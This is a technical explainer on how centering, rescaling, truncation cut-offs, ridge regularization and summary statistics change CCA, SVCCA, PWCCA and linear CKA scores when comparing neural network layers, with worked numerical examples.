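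The centering step is easy to miss when following a written recipe. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues summarize SVCCA by going straight from the two sets of neurons to the SVD. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers center the activations first in practice, and their survey lists column centering as the expected preprocessing for CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA. The survey also includes two measures, maximum matching similarity and the eigenspace overlap score, that stay the same under invertible linear transformations of the neurons but can change when a constant, such as 10, is added to every activation.

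CCA implementations differ in whether they center the activations or leave that to the user. In Ecco's *Analysis*, the part of a language-model toolkit that compares activations, the SVCCA function subtracts each neuron's mean before the SVD and keeps 20 directions by default. The plain CCA function passes raw activations to the main script from Google's repository. That script returns the neuron means along with the correlations, which suggests that it does its own centering. If so, it prevents the false correlation but does not correct an uncentered SVD that users run beforehand. *Ridge CCA* (ahwillia, 2020), a short piece of public code, is written for columns that already have a mean of zero.

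The choice of examples also affects the mean. If we center a ten-class dataset over all its images, the differences between class averages remain. Two networks that both separate the classes then share those differences, even if they represent the images within each class differently. Centering each class separately removes the differences between class averages. Kornblith and colleagues did this for linear CKA by computing the score within each CIFAR-10 class and averaging the results. The within-class scores resembled those for all images, so class averages alone did not explain the similarity in those networks.

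### Centering along the wrong axis

An activation matrix has two axes, and it is possible to subtract means along either. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, write centering as multiplication by a matrix. With $n$ examples in the rows of $X$, the matrix is

$$C_n=I_n-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The product $C_nX$ is the activation matrix with each neuron's mean over the examples removed. If we put a matrix of the same form, but of size $p$, on the right instead, the product $XC_p$ has each example's mean over the neurons removed.

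Subtracting each example's mean across its neurons generally leaves the neuron means nonzero. It also removes one direction from the layer, the equally weighted sum of all the neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for instance, an example with activations 3 and 1 becomes 1 and −1, and one with activations 2 and 6 becomes −2 and 2. The second neuron is now always the negative of the first, so the layer has only one dimension left.

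The introductory tutorial in Google's repository centers activations in two different ways. Before applying SVCCA to two networks trained on handwritten digits, it subtracts each neuron's mean over 10,000 examples. For the random baseline, it subtracts each example's mean over the 500 fake neurons.

This does not harm the baseline, because the random numbers come from a distribution with a mean of zero. With 10,000 examples, a neuron's average is typically within about 0.01 standard deviations of zero, so there is almost nothing to remove. The wrong subtraction does remove one direction, but the layer has 500 equally noisy directions and the tutorial keeps only 20. The CCA function also seems to center the data itself, which would remove the small remaining means before it computes the correlations.

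With real activations, the result would depend on how much the neuron means differ. In the example with 100 identical ReLU neurons, subtracting each example's mean would happen to remove most of the problem, because the average over the neurons is close to their shared mean. But if we double the activations of half the neurons in each layer, their means become twice as large as the others', and subtracting one number from a whole row can't remove both means. If we center only along this wrong axis and run CCA without recentering, the two unrelated layers still have a false correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.98 without any centering.

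It is easy to center activations along the wrong axis because researchers store them in two layouts. The tutorial puts neurons in rows, while Kornblith and colleagues put examples in rows, so the same line of code can center correctly in one project and wrongly in another. Ecco uses both layouts, transposing its matrices before computing linear CKA but not before computing CCA.

In transformers, the networks behind most language models, layer normalization subtracts the mean over neurons from each token's activations and then divides them by their standard deviation. Activations recorded right after this step still need their column means removed before CCA. These means can be large even though every row has a mean of zero, which may make the matrix look centered already.

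### Rescaling the neurons

Standardizing a layer means dividing each centered neuron by its standard deviation. As long as no neuron is constant, this is an invertible linear transformation, so it does not change the canonical correlations. CCA in effect already does a more thorough rescaling called whitening, which replaces the neurons with uncorrelated combinations of equal variance.

The other scores depend on the scale of the neurons. In the four-example layers from the first section, the first neurons of X and Y were identical, the second neurons had a correlation of 0.5, and all other correlations were zero. The table shows the scores for these layers at three choices of scale, with PWCCA weighted by layer X.

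| Standard deviations in X | Standard deviations in Y | Mean CCA | SVCCA, one direction kept | PWCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | undetermined | 0.75 | 0.625 |

Tripling one neuron in Y lowers SVCCA from its maximum to its minimum, because the truncation then keeps that neuron and drops the one that matches X. PWCCA does not change, since its weights come only from X. Standardizing X makes those weights equal, which lowers PWCCA to the plain average of the canonical correlations. In the last row, every direction has the same variance, so which one SVCCA keeps is arbitrary.

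Real layers seldom end in such a tie, because their neurons are correlated. After standardization, a direction has high variance if many neurons vary together along it, whereas before, one neuron with a large scale was enough. Standardizing could therefore help with the layer with one dominant neuron, where a 99% cut-off would keep 99 directions instead of one. But it also amplifies neurons that are barely active. If a ReLU neuron responds to just one image in 10,000, standardizing puts that image about 100 standard deviations above the mean, and the neuron counts as much as one that responds to half the images. A neuron that never responds has a standard deviation of zero, so the researcher has to drop it before standardizing.

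Standardizing also has a less obvious drawback. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score unaffected by both rotations of a layer and rescaling of individual neurons must be unaffected by every invertible linear transformation. Any invertible matrix $A$ factors as $A=USV^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal. Applying $A$ therefore amounts to a rotation, a rescaling of individual neurons and another rotation (the rotations may include reflections), and the score stays the same at each step.

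Linear CKA does not change when a layer is rotated, but it depends on the scale of individual neurons. Standardizing first removes the dependence on scale but makes the result depend on rotations, since otherwise it would have all of CCA's invariance. In the small example, where the standard deviations are 2 and 1 in both layers, standardizing lowers linear CKA from 0.96 to 0.625. If we first rotate each layer by 45 degrees, its two new neurons are equal mixtures of the old ones and have the same variance. Standardizing then changes only the overall scale, and linear CKA stays at 0.96.

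Whether to standardize depends on whether a neuron's scale is meaningful. Rescaling a ReLU neuron need not change the network's function, which suggests that its scale is not meaningful. Kornblith and colleagues argue, however, that training does not produce arbitrary scales. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the highest variance, so if training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. They also find that networks trained from different random initial weights have similar leading principal components.

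Multiplying a whole layer by one number does not change its CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA or linear CKA scores, but it can change the scores from regularized versions of CCA. The script in Google's repository, for example, can add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, and it drops neurons with very small activations. Kornblith and colleagues show that such a constant, $\kappa$, multiplies a direction's contribution to the sum of squared correlations by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$, where $\lambda$ is the direction's sum of squares in the activation matrix. If $\lambda$ is 100 times $\kappa$, the direction keeps 99% of its contribution, and if the two are equal, it keeps half. A tiny $\kappa$ affects only directions that are nearly constant. As $\kappa$ grows, a suitably normalized version of the score approaches linear CKA.

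Williams and colleagues build a similar range of options into the preprocessing. They center each layer and then mix the original activations with the whitened ones, in proportions set by a parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ the layer is fully whitened and the comparison has CCA's invariance, including to constant offsets. At $\alpha=1$ the layer is only centered, so the scale of each direction fully affects the comparison. Klabunde and colleagues' table of invariances indicates that the choice of units matters for values in between, since multiplying the whole layer by 10 gives the unwhitened part more influence.

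### Two cases where only the scale differs

Pairs of layers that differ only in the scale and offset of each neuron are a natural test of these claims. Batch normalization, for example, creates such pairs in some networks. In a trained network, it subtracts a fixed number from each neuron's activation (or from each filter's activations in a convolutional layer), divides by another, and applies a learned scale and offset.

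CCA should give a score of 1 for the layers before and after batch normalization. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare them in a convolutional network and found nearly perfect similarity. They attribute the slight reduction to truncation, because batch normalization changes which directions make up 99% of the variance. Google's repository describes the two layers as representationally identical, which is right for CCA but only approximately right for SVCCA. The reduction was small in this network but may not be in others, as the example with the tripled neuron shows.

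The other case comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who trained ten translation Transformers from different random weights. Each encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has 12 sublayers. For every sublayer in one network, they looked for the most similar sublayer in another and counted how often the two were in the same position. Random guessing would get this right about 8% of the time.

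Each sublayer begins with layer normalization, followed by a step that multiplies each neuron by a learned number. The researchers recorded activations before and after this multiplication. These are the percentages of correct matches:

| Score | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Mean squared CCA | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| SVCCA, plain average | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| SVCCA, average of squares | 85.4 | 86.9 |
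| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.2 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 |
| RBF CKA, width 0.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 |

RBF CKA is a nonlinear version of CKA in which the similarity of two examples decreases as the distance between them grows. A width parameter, expressed as a fraction of the median distance between examples, controls how quickly it decreases.

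Each CCA row has the same value in both columns, as the proof requires. Linear CKA gains 17 points, so the learned scales must contain information about a sublayer's position that is consistent across training runs. Part of this information concerns the type of sublayer. The encoder alternates between attention sublayers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately. After the multiplication, linear CKA gives higher similarity scores to pairs of sublayers of the same type, while the other methods do not.

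Mean CCA finds more of the matching sublayers than linear CKA before the multiplication but fewer after it, so which method looks better depends on where the activations are recorded. More scale information does not help every score, since the narrowest RBF version loses 3.4 points.

The multiplication changes only the scale of each neuron, so standardizing the neurons before the comparison would make the two columns equal for every method. For linear CKA, this would remove the scale information responsible for the 17-point gain. The experiment is therefore a reason not to standardize by default, at least if the aim is to find corresponding layers.

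### Scaling each example to unit length

Researchers sometimes divide each example's activations by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that every row of the matrix has length 1. This scaling is common before cosine-based comparisons. Klabunde and colleagues list it as expected preprocessing for a few similarity measures, but not for CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA or CKA.

Unlike standardizing, dividing each row by a number computed from all its activations is not a linear transformation of the neurons. The divisor varies between rows, so the new columns are generally not linear combinations of the old ones. This generally changes their span, so CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations doesn't apply. If a layer has only one ReLU neuron, every positive activation becomes 1, and the only information left is whether the neuron was active.

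Unit-length scaling can raise or lower the score. Suppose two layers produce the same pattern of activations for each example, but each layer multiplies it by a different size, and the sizes are unrelated to the pattern and to each other. If the patterns average to zero and each layer's sizes have a standard deviation of $c$ times their mean, every canonical correlation is $1/(1+c^2)$. The mean CCA is therefore 0.8 for $c=0.5$ and 0.5 for $c=1$. Unit-length scaling removes the sizes and raises the score to 1.

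Suppose the layers' activation patterns are unrelated but their sizes vary together, perhaps because high-contrast images produce stronger activations throughout both networks. If the patterns have nonzero means, as they do in a ReLU layer, many neurons rise and fall together with the size. CCA finds this as one strong correlation. Centering does not remove it, because the size still varies from example to example, but unit-length scaling does. The shared variation in size is a real similarity between the layers, so whether to remove it depends on whether the researcher wants to count overall response strength as similarity.

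In the Transformers that Kornblith and colleagues studied, there is a partial case for removing the overall size of each token's activations. Every sublayer starts with layer normalization, which discards this size before the sublayer uses the activations. The size still matters to the network, though, because each sublayer's output is added to the unnormalized activations, and the same output changes a large vector less than a small one. Right after layer normalization, all rows already have practically the same length, so scaling them to unit length would only change the units.

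The order of the steps matters too. If we center the neurons and then scale the rows, the scaling divides the entries in each column by different numbers. The column no longer has a mean of zero, so we have to center again before the SVD or CCA step. Centering first also changes the row lengths, which then measure each example's distance from the average example instead of from zero. An example close to the average has a short row after centering, and scaling that row to length 1 magnifies its small deviation from the average, including any noise.

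## Discarding low-variance directions before the comparison

After centering and any rescaling, SVCCA keeps only the highest-variance directions of each layer. This requires a cut-off, and a cut-off described as 99% can keep very different numbers of directions in different papers and programs.

### What truncation does to a score

Let $X$ be a centered activation matrix. The singular value decomposition factors it as $X=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$. The columns of $U$ are the layer's principal directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$, each a combination of neurons scaled to length 1, and they are uncorrelated with one another. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the variance along direction $i$ is $\sigma_i^2/(n-1)$. SVCCA uses these factors as follows:

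1. Factor both centered layers, which gives $U_X$ and $U_Y$.
2. Use the singular values to choose how many directions to keep, $k_X$ for one layer and $k_Y$ for the other.
3. Keep the first $k_X$ columns of $U_X$ and the first $k_Y$ columns of $U_Y$.
4. Multiply the transpose of the first set by the second. The singular values of the product are the canonical correlations.
5. Average them.

The product in step 4 is the top left block of $U_X^{\mathsf T}U_Y$, the matrix that plain CCA uses. Deleting rows or columns of a matrix can't increase any of its singular values. Truncation therefore never raises an individual canonical correlation, but it raises the average when it removes enough low correlations from the end of the list.

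Google's introductory tutorial on notebook.community compares two networks trained on handwritten digits. Their second hidden layers, with 500 neurons each, had a mean CCA correlation of 0.407 on 10,000 images. Truncating each layer to 20 directions raised the mean to 0.733, even though the 20 remaining correlations were lower on average than the 20 highest between the full layers, which had averaged 0.958.

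The SVCCA score also depends on the divisor used in the last step. Raghu and colleagues write the score as the sum of the correlations divided by the size of the smaller layer, which in their notation is the size before truncation, even though truncation leaves fewer correlations to add up. Kornblith and colleagues and the tutorial divide by the number of directions kept in the smaller truncated layer. Applying Raghu and colleagues' 2017 formula literally to the digit networks would give a score of about 0.03 instead of 0.733.

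The formula as written would also give a layer compared with itself a score below 1 whenever truncation dropped any directions. Raghu and colleagues report nearly perfect similarity between layers before and after batch normalization, so either their cut-off dropped very little or their code divided by the number of directions kept.

### Layers A, B and C

Raghu and colleagues give an example to explain why CCA needs truncation first. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C have 200 each, and in both, 50 directions match A perfectly. The other 150 directions are noise in B, but in C they are useful directions that A lacks. CCA returns 50 correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. They argue that these cases are very different, because A captures everything important in B but only a quarter of what is important in C, and they propose truncation to tell them apart.

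Suppose truncation works as intended, reducing B to its 50 matching directions and leaving C with all 200. A still has 50 directions, all of which match, so the average is 1 for both pairs. Dividing by the smaller layer's original size gives the same result, because that is also 50. The difference appears only in the number of directions kept, 50 for B and 200 for C, which the score does not include.

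The eigenspace overlap score would separate the two cases because it divides the sum of the squared correlations by the larger of the two dimensions. *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, gives this definition (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). After truncation, the score would be 1 for A and B and 0.25 for A and C.

Truncation does help when both layers are wide. Two layers like B that share their 50 signal directions but have unrelated noise would have a mean CCA of 0.25, ignoring chance correlations. Truncation would raise this to 1. Two layers like C that share only 50 directions would stay at 0.25 even after truncation.

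This works only if the noise has little variance, because the cut-off depends on a direction's variance and not on whether it is useful. Suppose the 50 signal directions in B have equal variance. Each of the 150 noise directions must then have less than about 1/297 of the variance of a signal direction for a cut-off at 99% of the variance to remove them all. If each has 1/100, the cut-off keeps 99 of them, and the score for the two layers like B falls from 1 to 0.34. Truncation would also discard the useful directions in C if they had as little variance as the noise in B.

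### Three different cut-offs called 99%

In their main text, Raghu and colleagues say they generally keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. In their appendix, they instead describe keeping the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to at least 99% of the total. The two rules give different results because variance is proportional to the square of a singular value. The appendix rule doesn't square the values, so it gives much more weight to the many directions with small singular values.

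Kornblith and colleagues describe the cut-off in terms of cumulative variance, which means summing squared singular values. For their convolutional networks they used a threshold of 0.99, citing Raghu and colleagues' recommendation. If both groups ran what their papers describe, the same threshold produced different truncations. The difference is harder to notice because $\lambda$ stands for a singular value in the 2017 appendix and a squared one in Kornblith and colleagues' paper.

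ReSi's appendix defines SVCCA with another rule, which removes every component that explains less than a fixed percentage of the variance, usually 1%. But according to the list of settings a few pages later, the benchmark kept just enough components to explain 99% of the total variance.

To see how far apart these rules are, take a layer with 500 directions whose singular values are $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots, 1/500$. The singular values add up to 6.793 and their squares to 1.643. Suppose a second layer has the same singular values, its first 50 principal directions match those of the first layer, and everything else is unrelated. With so many examples that chance correlations are negligible, the rules give these results:

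| What the rule requires | Directions kept | Share of variance kept | SVCCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values add up to 99% of their sum | 468 | 99.99% | 0.11 |
| Variances add up to 99% of the total | 54 | 99.0% | 0.93 |
| Each direction has at least 1% of the variance | 7 | 92.0% | 1.00 |

A researcher could report almost no similarity or perfect similarity for the same two layers and describe the cut-off as 99% in either case. The two cumulative rules agree more closely when the variances are nearly equal. With 500 directions of equal variance, both keep 495. The rule for individual components would keep none, because each direction has only 0.2% of the variance.

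The tutorial also calculates the fraction of variance explained without squaring the singular values. It divides the sum of the first 20 by the sum of all 500 and gets 0.508. Squaring would increase this fraction because it gives the largest values more weight. In the layer with singular values $1/i$, the first 20 directions account for 53% of the sum of singular values but 97% of the variance. The tutorial is still correct that 20 directions explain more than half of the variance, but the true share may be much higher.

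Current software does not follow a single rule. Spectre's *Comparator Svcca*, the documentation of a library for comparing networks, describes the threshold as the fraction of variance to preserve and gives a default of 0.99. That matches the variance rule, but the tutorial describes its unsquared sum in the same words. Ecco, the language-model toolkit, uses neither rule and keeps 20 directions. Users can test which rule a program follows by giving it a layer with singular values $1/i$ and checking whether it keeps 54 directions or 468. They should also check how many correlations the program averages, since Spectre averages only five by default.

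### Why the score depends on scale and can jump

CCA is invariant to affine transformations, which are invertible linear transformations plus constant offsets. Truncation breaks this invariance in SVCCA, although the abstract of the SVCCA paper describes the method as invariant to affine transformations. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists SVCCA as invariant only to orthogonal transformations, uniform scaling of the whole layer and constant offsets.

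Let $X=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ be the singular value decomposition of the layer's activations. If we rotate the neurons with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, then $XQ=U\Sigma(Q^{\mathsf T}V)^{\mathsf T}$. The columns of $U$ and the singular values don't change, so the cut-off keeps the same subspace. Multiplying the layer by 10 multiplies every singular value by 10, which leaves each one's share of the total unchanged. Multiplying by a general invertible matrix $A$ generally changes both $U$ and the singular values. The layer still has the same span, but a different part of it may now have the highest variance and be kept by the cut-off.

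We can make truncation keep any part of a layer by remixing the layer's neurons so that this part has the most variance. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 directions and are otherwise unrelated, and we keep 50 directions from each. If we amplify the shared directions in both layers, the SVCCA score is 1. If we instead amplify 50 unrelated directions in each, the score is 0. Mean CCA is 0.25 in both cases.

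A small change in variance can also change the score abruptly. In the four-example layers from the first section, X and Y share $e_1$, and $e_2$ in X is at 60 degrees to $f$ in Y, which gives a mean CCA of 0.75. Shrinking the second neuron of X until $e_2$ holds 0.5% of the layer's variance doesn't change this angle, but a 99% variance cut-off then drops $e_2$. Only the perfect match along $e_1$ remains, so the mean CCA rises to 1.

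The score jumps from 0.75 to 1 as $e_2$'s share of the variance falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, crossing the 1% cutoff. The rule from the 2017 appendix would keep $e_2$ at 0.5%, because its singular value is 6.6% of the sum of the singular values. That rule would drop $e_2$ only when its share of the variance fell to about 0.01%. If we divided by the original size of the smaller layer, dropping $e_2$ would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.5 instead of raising it to 1.

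A single direction has less effect in wide layers, since adding one to a layer with $k$ kept directions changes the average by at most $1/(k+1)$, or less than 0.02 for $k=54$. The average can still jump when many directions with similar variance cross the cut-off together, as with the noise in layer B. The number of directions kept may also change during training, so a curve of SVCCA scores over training can rise or fall partly because the average covers a different number of correlations at each point.

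### Keeping the same number of directions in every layer

A researcher can keep a fixed number of directions, such as the 20 in the tutorial or the ten in Kang and colleagues' study of limited numbers of neurons, instead of a fixed percentage of the variance. All comparisons on the same $n$ examples then have the same null baseline, a mean squared correlation of $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ directions. With a percentage cut-off, the baseline is higher for layers whose variance is spread over more directions.

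Sometimes only a few directions can be kept because there are few examples. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to predict activity in the mouse visual system. They used CCA, citing Raghu and colleagues, as one of four scores of how well the network's representations align with biological ones. The network has millions of units, but another of their analyses represents its responses by only 48 points, one per stimulus. In a CCA comparison of that size, the baseline for the mean squared correlation would be 0.21 with ten directions and 0.43 with 20. With 47 directions, any two layers would score 1.

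The same number of directions can account for very different shares of the variance in different layers. The top 20 directions account for 97% of the variance in the layer with singular values $1/i$, but 4% in a layer with 500 directions of equal variance. If two layers have the same span and nearly equal variance in every direction, their top 20 directions may be nearly uncorrelated. Two random sets of 20 directions in a 500-dimensional space have a mean squared correlation of 0.04, even though CCA on the full layers would give 1.

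Keeping a fixed number of directions can also mean keeping more than two networks share. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the 64-neuron next-to-last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, as many as there are classes. If ten leading directions match and we keep 20, the other ten lower the score to about 0.5. The difference between this layer's score and that of an earlier layer with more shared directions would then partly reflect how many of the first 20 directions are shared, not how well the shared ones match.

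### Weighting directions instead of cutting them off

Instead of keeping or dropping each direction, we can give low-variance directions less weight. Kornblith and colleagues show how by rewriting the scores in terms of principal directions. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal direction of X and $u_Y^j$ the $j$-th of Y. Their squared overlap, $o_{ij}=\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$, is the squared correlation between them. Let $\lambda_X^i$ and $\lambda_Y^j$ be the squared singular values, which are proportional to the variances. Then

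$$\text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}o_{ij}$$

and

$$\text{linear CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}o_{ij}\,\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2\;\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

Mean squared CCA and linear CKA add up the same overlaps over all pairs of directions. Mean squared CCA weights the overlaps equally, whereas linear CKA multiplies each one by the variances of its two directions. Truncation is intermediate, since it gives directions above the cut-off a weight of 1 and those below it a weight of 0.

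Ridge-regularized CCA, or ridge CCA, replaces the abrupt cut-off with a smooth one. It comes from work in econometrics in 1976, and Klabunde and colleagues' survey recommends it when neurons are nearly linear combinations of one another. It adds a penalty for large weights to the correlation that CCA maximizes:

$$\frac{(Xw)^{\mathsf T}(Yv)}{\sqrt{\lVert Xw\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert Yv\rVert^2+\kappa\lVert v\rVert^2}}.$$

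The penalty affects low-variance directions most because they need the largest weights:

1. To make $Xw$ equal to the principal direction $u_X^i$, which has length 1, we need weights with $\lVert w\rVert^2=1/\lambda_X^i$.
2. The first square root in the denominator is then $\sqrt{1+\kappa/\lambda_X^i}$ instead of 1.
3. Squaring the whole expression multiplies the contribution of $u_X^i$ by $\lambda_X^i/(\lambda_X^i+\kappa)$, and the same happens for Y.

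The sum of these contributions shrinks toward zero as $\kappa$ grows, so it needs a new denominator. Kornblith and colleagues consider several, including one with the same form as the denominator of linear CKA but with the weights $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$ in place of $\lambda$. If $\kappa=0$, all weights are 1, and for layers of equal width the score is mean squared CCA. If $\kappa$ is very large, the weights are nearly proportional to $\lambda$, and the score approaches linear CKA. If we apply a large penalty to only one layer and use a different denominator, the score approaches the share of that layer's variance that a linear regression on the other layer explains.

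The 60-degree example shows the transition. Suppose $e_2$ holds 0.5% of the variance in X, $f$ holds 0.5% of the variance in Y, and $\kappa$ is expressed as a fraction of each layer's total sum of squares.

| $\kappa$ | Weight of the small direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean squared CCA) | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 0.0005 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Very large (linear CKA) | Proportional to variance | 1.00 |

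The score no longer jumps when the variance of a direction changes slightly. With $\kappa=0.005$, raising the low-variance directions' share of the total variance from 0.9% to 1.1% lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.76. With a 99% variance cut-off, the same change would lower the mean squared correlation from 1 to 0.625.

Google's script adds a small constant to the variances for stability, which is the same penalty. The tutorial sets it to $10^{-10}$, which affects only directions with almost no variance. Spectre's numerical stability setting defaults to about $10^{-7}$. Constants this small hardly change a typical score, but raising the constant to prevent an error moves the score toward linear CKA.

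Kornblith and colleagues advise against using ridge CCA to explore networks because the researcher has to choose the ridge penalty $\kappa$. Choosing it by cross-validation (testing each value on examples left out of the fit) takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on the number of examples. Cross-validation also selects the value that gives the best predictions of one layer from the other, and that value need not give the best measure of similarity.

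The partial whitening method from Williams and colleagues is also gradual, but it treats the smallest directions differently from ridge CCA. It replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\alpha\sigma+(1-\alpha)$. If the largest singular value is 1 and $\alpha=0.5$, the largest direction keeps a size of 1, while one with almost no variance gets a size of about 0.5. Ridge CCA would reduce the second direction's weight almost to zero.

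Linear CKA has no cut-off to choose, but its weighting can be extreme. For example, two layers that again have singular values $1/i$ could match in only their first principal directions, or in all of them except the first.

| Score | Only the first direction matches | All but the first match |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA, 500 directions | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Mean squared correlation, 54 directions kept | 0.02 | 0.98 |
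| Linear CKA | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The first direction holds 61% of the variance and almost entirely determines linear CKA, which weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. The same direction has very little effect on CCA. Keeping only enough directions to explain 99% of the variance does not bring the two scores much closer, because CCA still counts all of those directions equally.

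### Whether low-variance directions are noise

Raghu and colleagues justify truncation by saying that many low-variance directions in neural networks are primarily noise. This could mean that the network doesn't need these directions for its task, or that another training run wouldn't reproduce them, and the two claims require different evidence. In a trained network without random components, this noise isn't random error in the usual sense, because the same input always produces the same activations.

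Raghu and colleagues tested how many directions a layer needs. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, found the directions that SVCCA matched best between them, and restricted a 512-neuron layer to the top few. With 25 directions and no retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. They needed many more when they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for high activation. They also compressed several of the top layers in succession, in one case to 0.35 of their original size, with hardly any loss of performance.

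These results show that a network can do its task with a small part of a layer. They are weaker evidence about whether low-variance directions matter, because the experiment ranked directions by SVCCA, not variance alone. A high-variance direction could be absent from the top 25 because the other network lacked it. The test also measured overall accuracy on ten equally common classes, which could hide the loss of something the network uses only occasionally.

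Variance cut-offs are especially likely to discard rare features. A neuron that outputs 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.25, while one that outputs 1 on only one example in 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001. If a layer consists of ten uncorrelated neurons of the first kind and one of the second, both cumulative 99% rules discard the rare neuron. The next layer may still depend on it, and a large outgoing weight can make its effect arbitrarily large on the examples where it outputs 1.

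Evidence from convolutional networks suggests that high-variance directions are more reproducible than low-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues took the principal directions of a layer in one network and multiplied them by a second network's table of similarities between examples. For the leading directions, this had nearly the same effect as using the first network's own table, but the match held for far fewer directions than the layer had neurons. They also argue that distances between examples depend mainly on high-variance directions and are useful in practice, such as for transferring the style of one image to another.

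They conclude that low-variance directions should count for less, which is close to Raghu and colleagues' view, but they prefer linear CKA's weighting to a cut-off. In their convolutional networks, no SVCCA cut-off they tried revealed the order of the layers. They leave open whether another weighting would suit particular settings better.

Results from translation Transformers are evidence against discarding low-variance directions. Discarding them made canonical correlations less accurate at identifying matching sublayers at all four points where activations were recorded. The largest drop came after each sublayer had added its output to its input, where mean CCA found 90.9% of the matches and SVCCA, which discards these directions, found 75.9%. If the discarded directions had contained only variation specific to one training run, removing them should have made matching easier, so at least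 some of them were consistent across runs in these networks.

The tutorial for Google's code calls SVCCA a heuristic and warns that low variance may not mean a lack of meaningful signal in networks with saturating nonlinearities. A saturating neuron's output levels off near a fixed limit, so large differences in its input can produce small differences in its output. Low variance may then reflect the shape of the neuron's response rather than how much the input matters.

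There is also a numerical reason to truncate. A low-variance direction can be too imprecise to compare even if it is important to the network. Kornblith and colleagues note that CCA is sensitive to small disturbances when a layer's largest singular value is much larger than its smallest. CCA rescales every direction to the same variance, which magnifies errors in the small ones. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.001 and rounding or another disturbance adds an independent error of the same size, the correlation between the original and disturbed versions is only 0.71. The same error in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the correlation above 0.999999.

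## Turning many correlations into one score

After centering, rescaling and truncation, CCA returns a list of canonical correlations, one for each direction of the smaller layer. Two untruncated layers of 500 neurons each give 500 correlations. The last step reduces this list to a single score, and researchers have at least seven ways of doing it.

Suppose a comparison gives four correlations: 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the formulas below, $c$ is the number of correlations and $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th highest.

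| Summary | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$ | 0.50 |
| Mean square | $\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i^2$ | 0.415 |
| Mean of the top two | $\frac{1}{2}(\rho_1+\rho_2)$ | 0.90 |
| Mean up to 98% of the total | Mean of the fewest leading $\rho_i$ that reach 98% of the sum | 0.50 |
| Mean of the significant correlations | Mean of the $\rho_i$ that pass Bartlett's test | 0.90 or 0.50 |
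| Fisher sum | $\sum_{i=1}^{c}\operatorname{artanh}\rho_i$, with $\rho_i$ capped at 0.999 | 5.10 |
| PWCCA, weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 | $\sum_{i=1}^{c}\alpha_i\rho_i$ | 0.85 |

### Counting every direction equally

The plain mean gives every canonical direction equal weight, regardless of how much it matters to the layer. Morcos and colleagues argue that networks usually don't need all of a layer's dimensions to perform well, so the mean typically underestimates how similar two layers are.

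The mean square rests on the same assumption but measures each match by shared variance instead of correlation. In the example, squaring cuts each 0.1 to 0.01, so the two weak correlations contribute almost nothing. The score is never higher than the plain mean, and equals it only if every correlation is 0 or 1.

Kornblith and colleagues identify the mean squared correlation with Yanai's GCD measure and note that several statistical packages report the sum of the squares as Pillai's trace. In the example, Yanai's measure is 0.415 and Pillai's trace is 1.66. An R package by Kisung You lets users choose between the two. Its documentation cites the 2017 SVCCA paper for Pillai's trace, although that paper averages the correlations without squaring them.

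### Averaging only part of the list

If most of the list is noise, a researcher can average only the highest $k$ correlations. This assumes that the $k$ directions that match best are the ones that matter. Because the list is sorted, the score can only fall or stay the same as $k$ grows, so a small $k$ makes any two layers look more alike. Spectre, which computes five correlations by default, can return their median, minimum or maximum instead of their mean. For the four correlations in the example, the median would be 0.45, the minimum 0.1 and the maximum 1.0.

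Another rule keeps the highest correlations until they add up to a fixed share of the total. According to the tutorial on notebook.community, the main function in Google's code does this when it computes the value it labels "mean", with a default share of 0.98. This is a share of the total correlation, so it is separate from the 99% of variance that SVCCA keeps.

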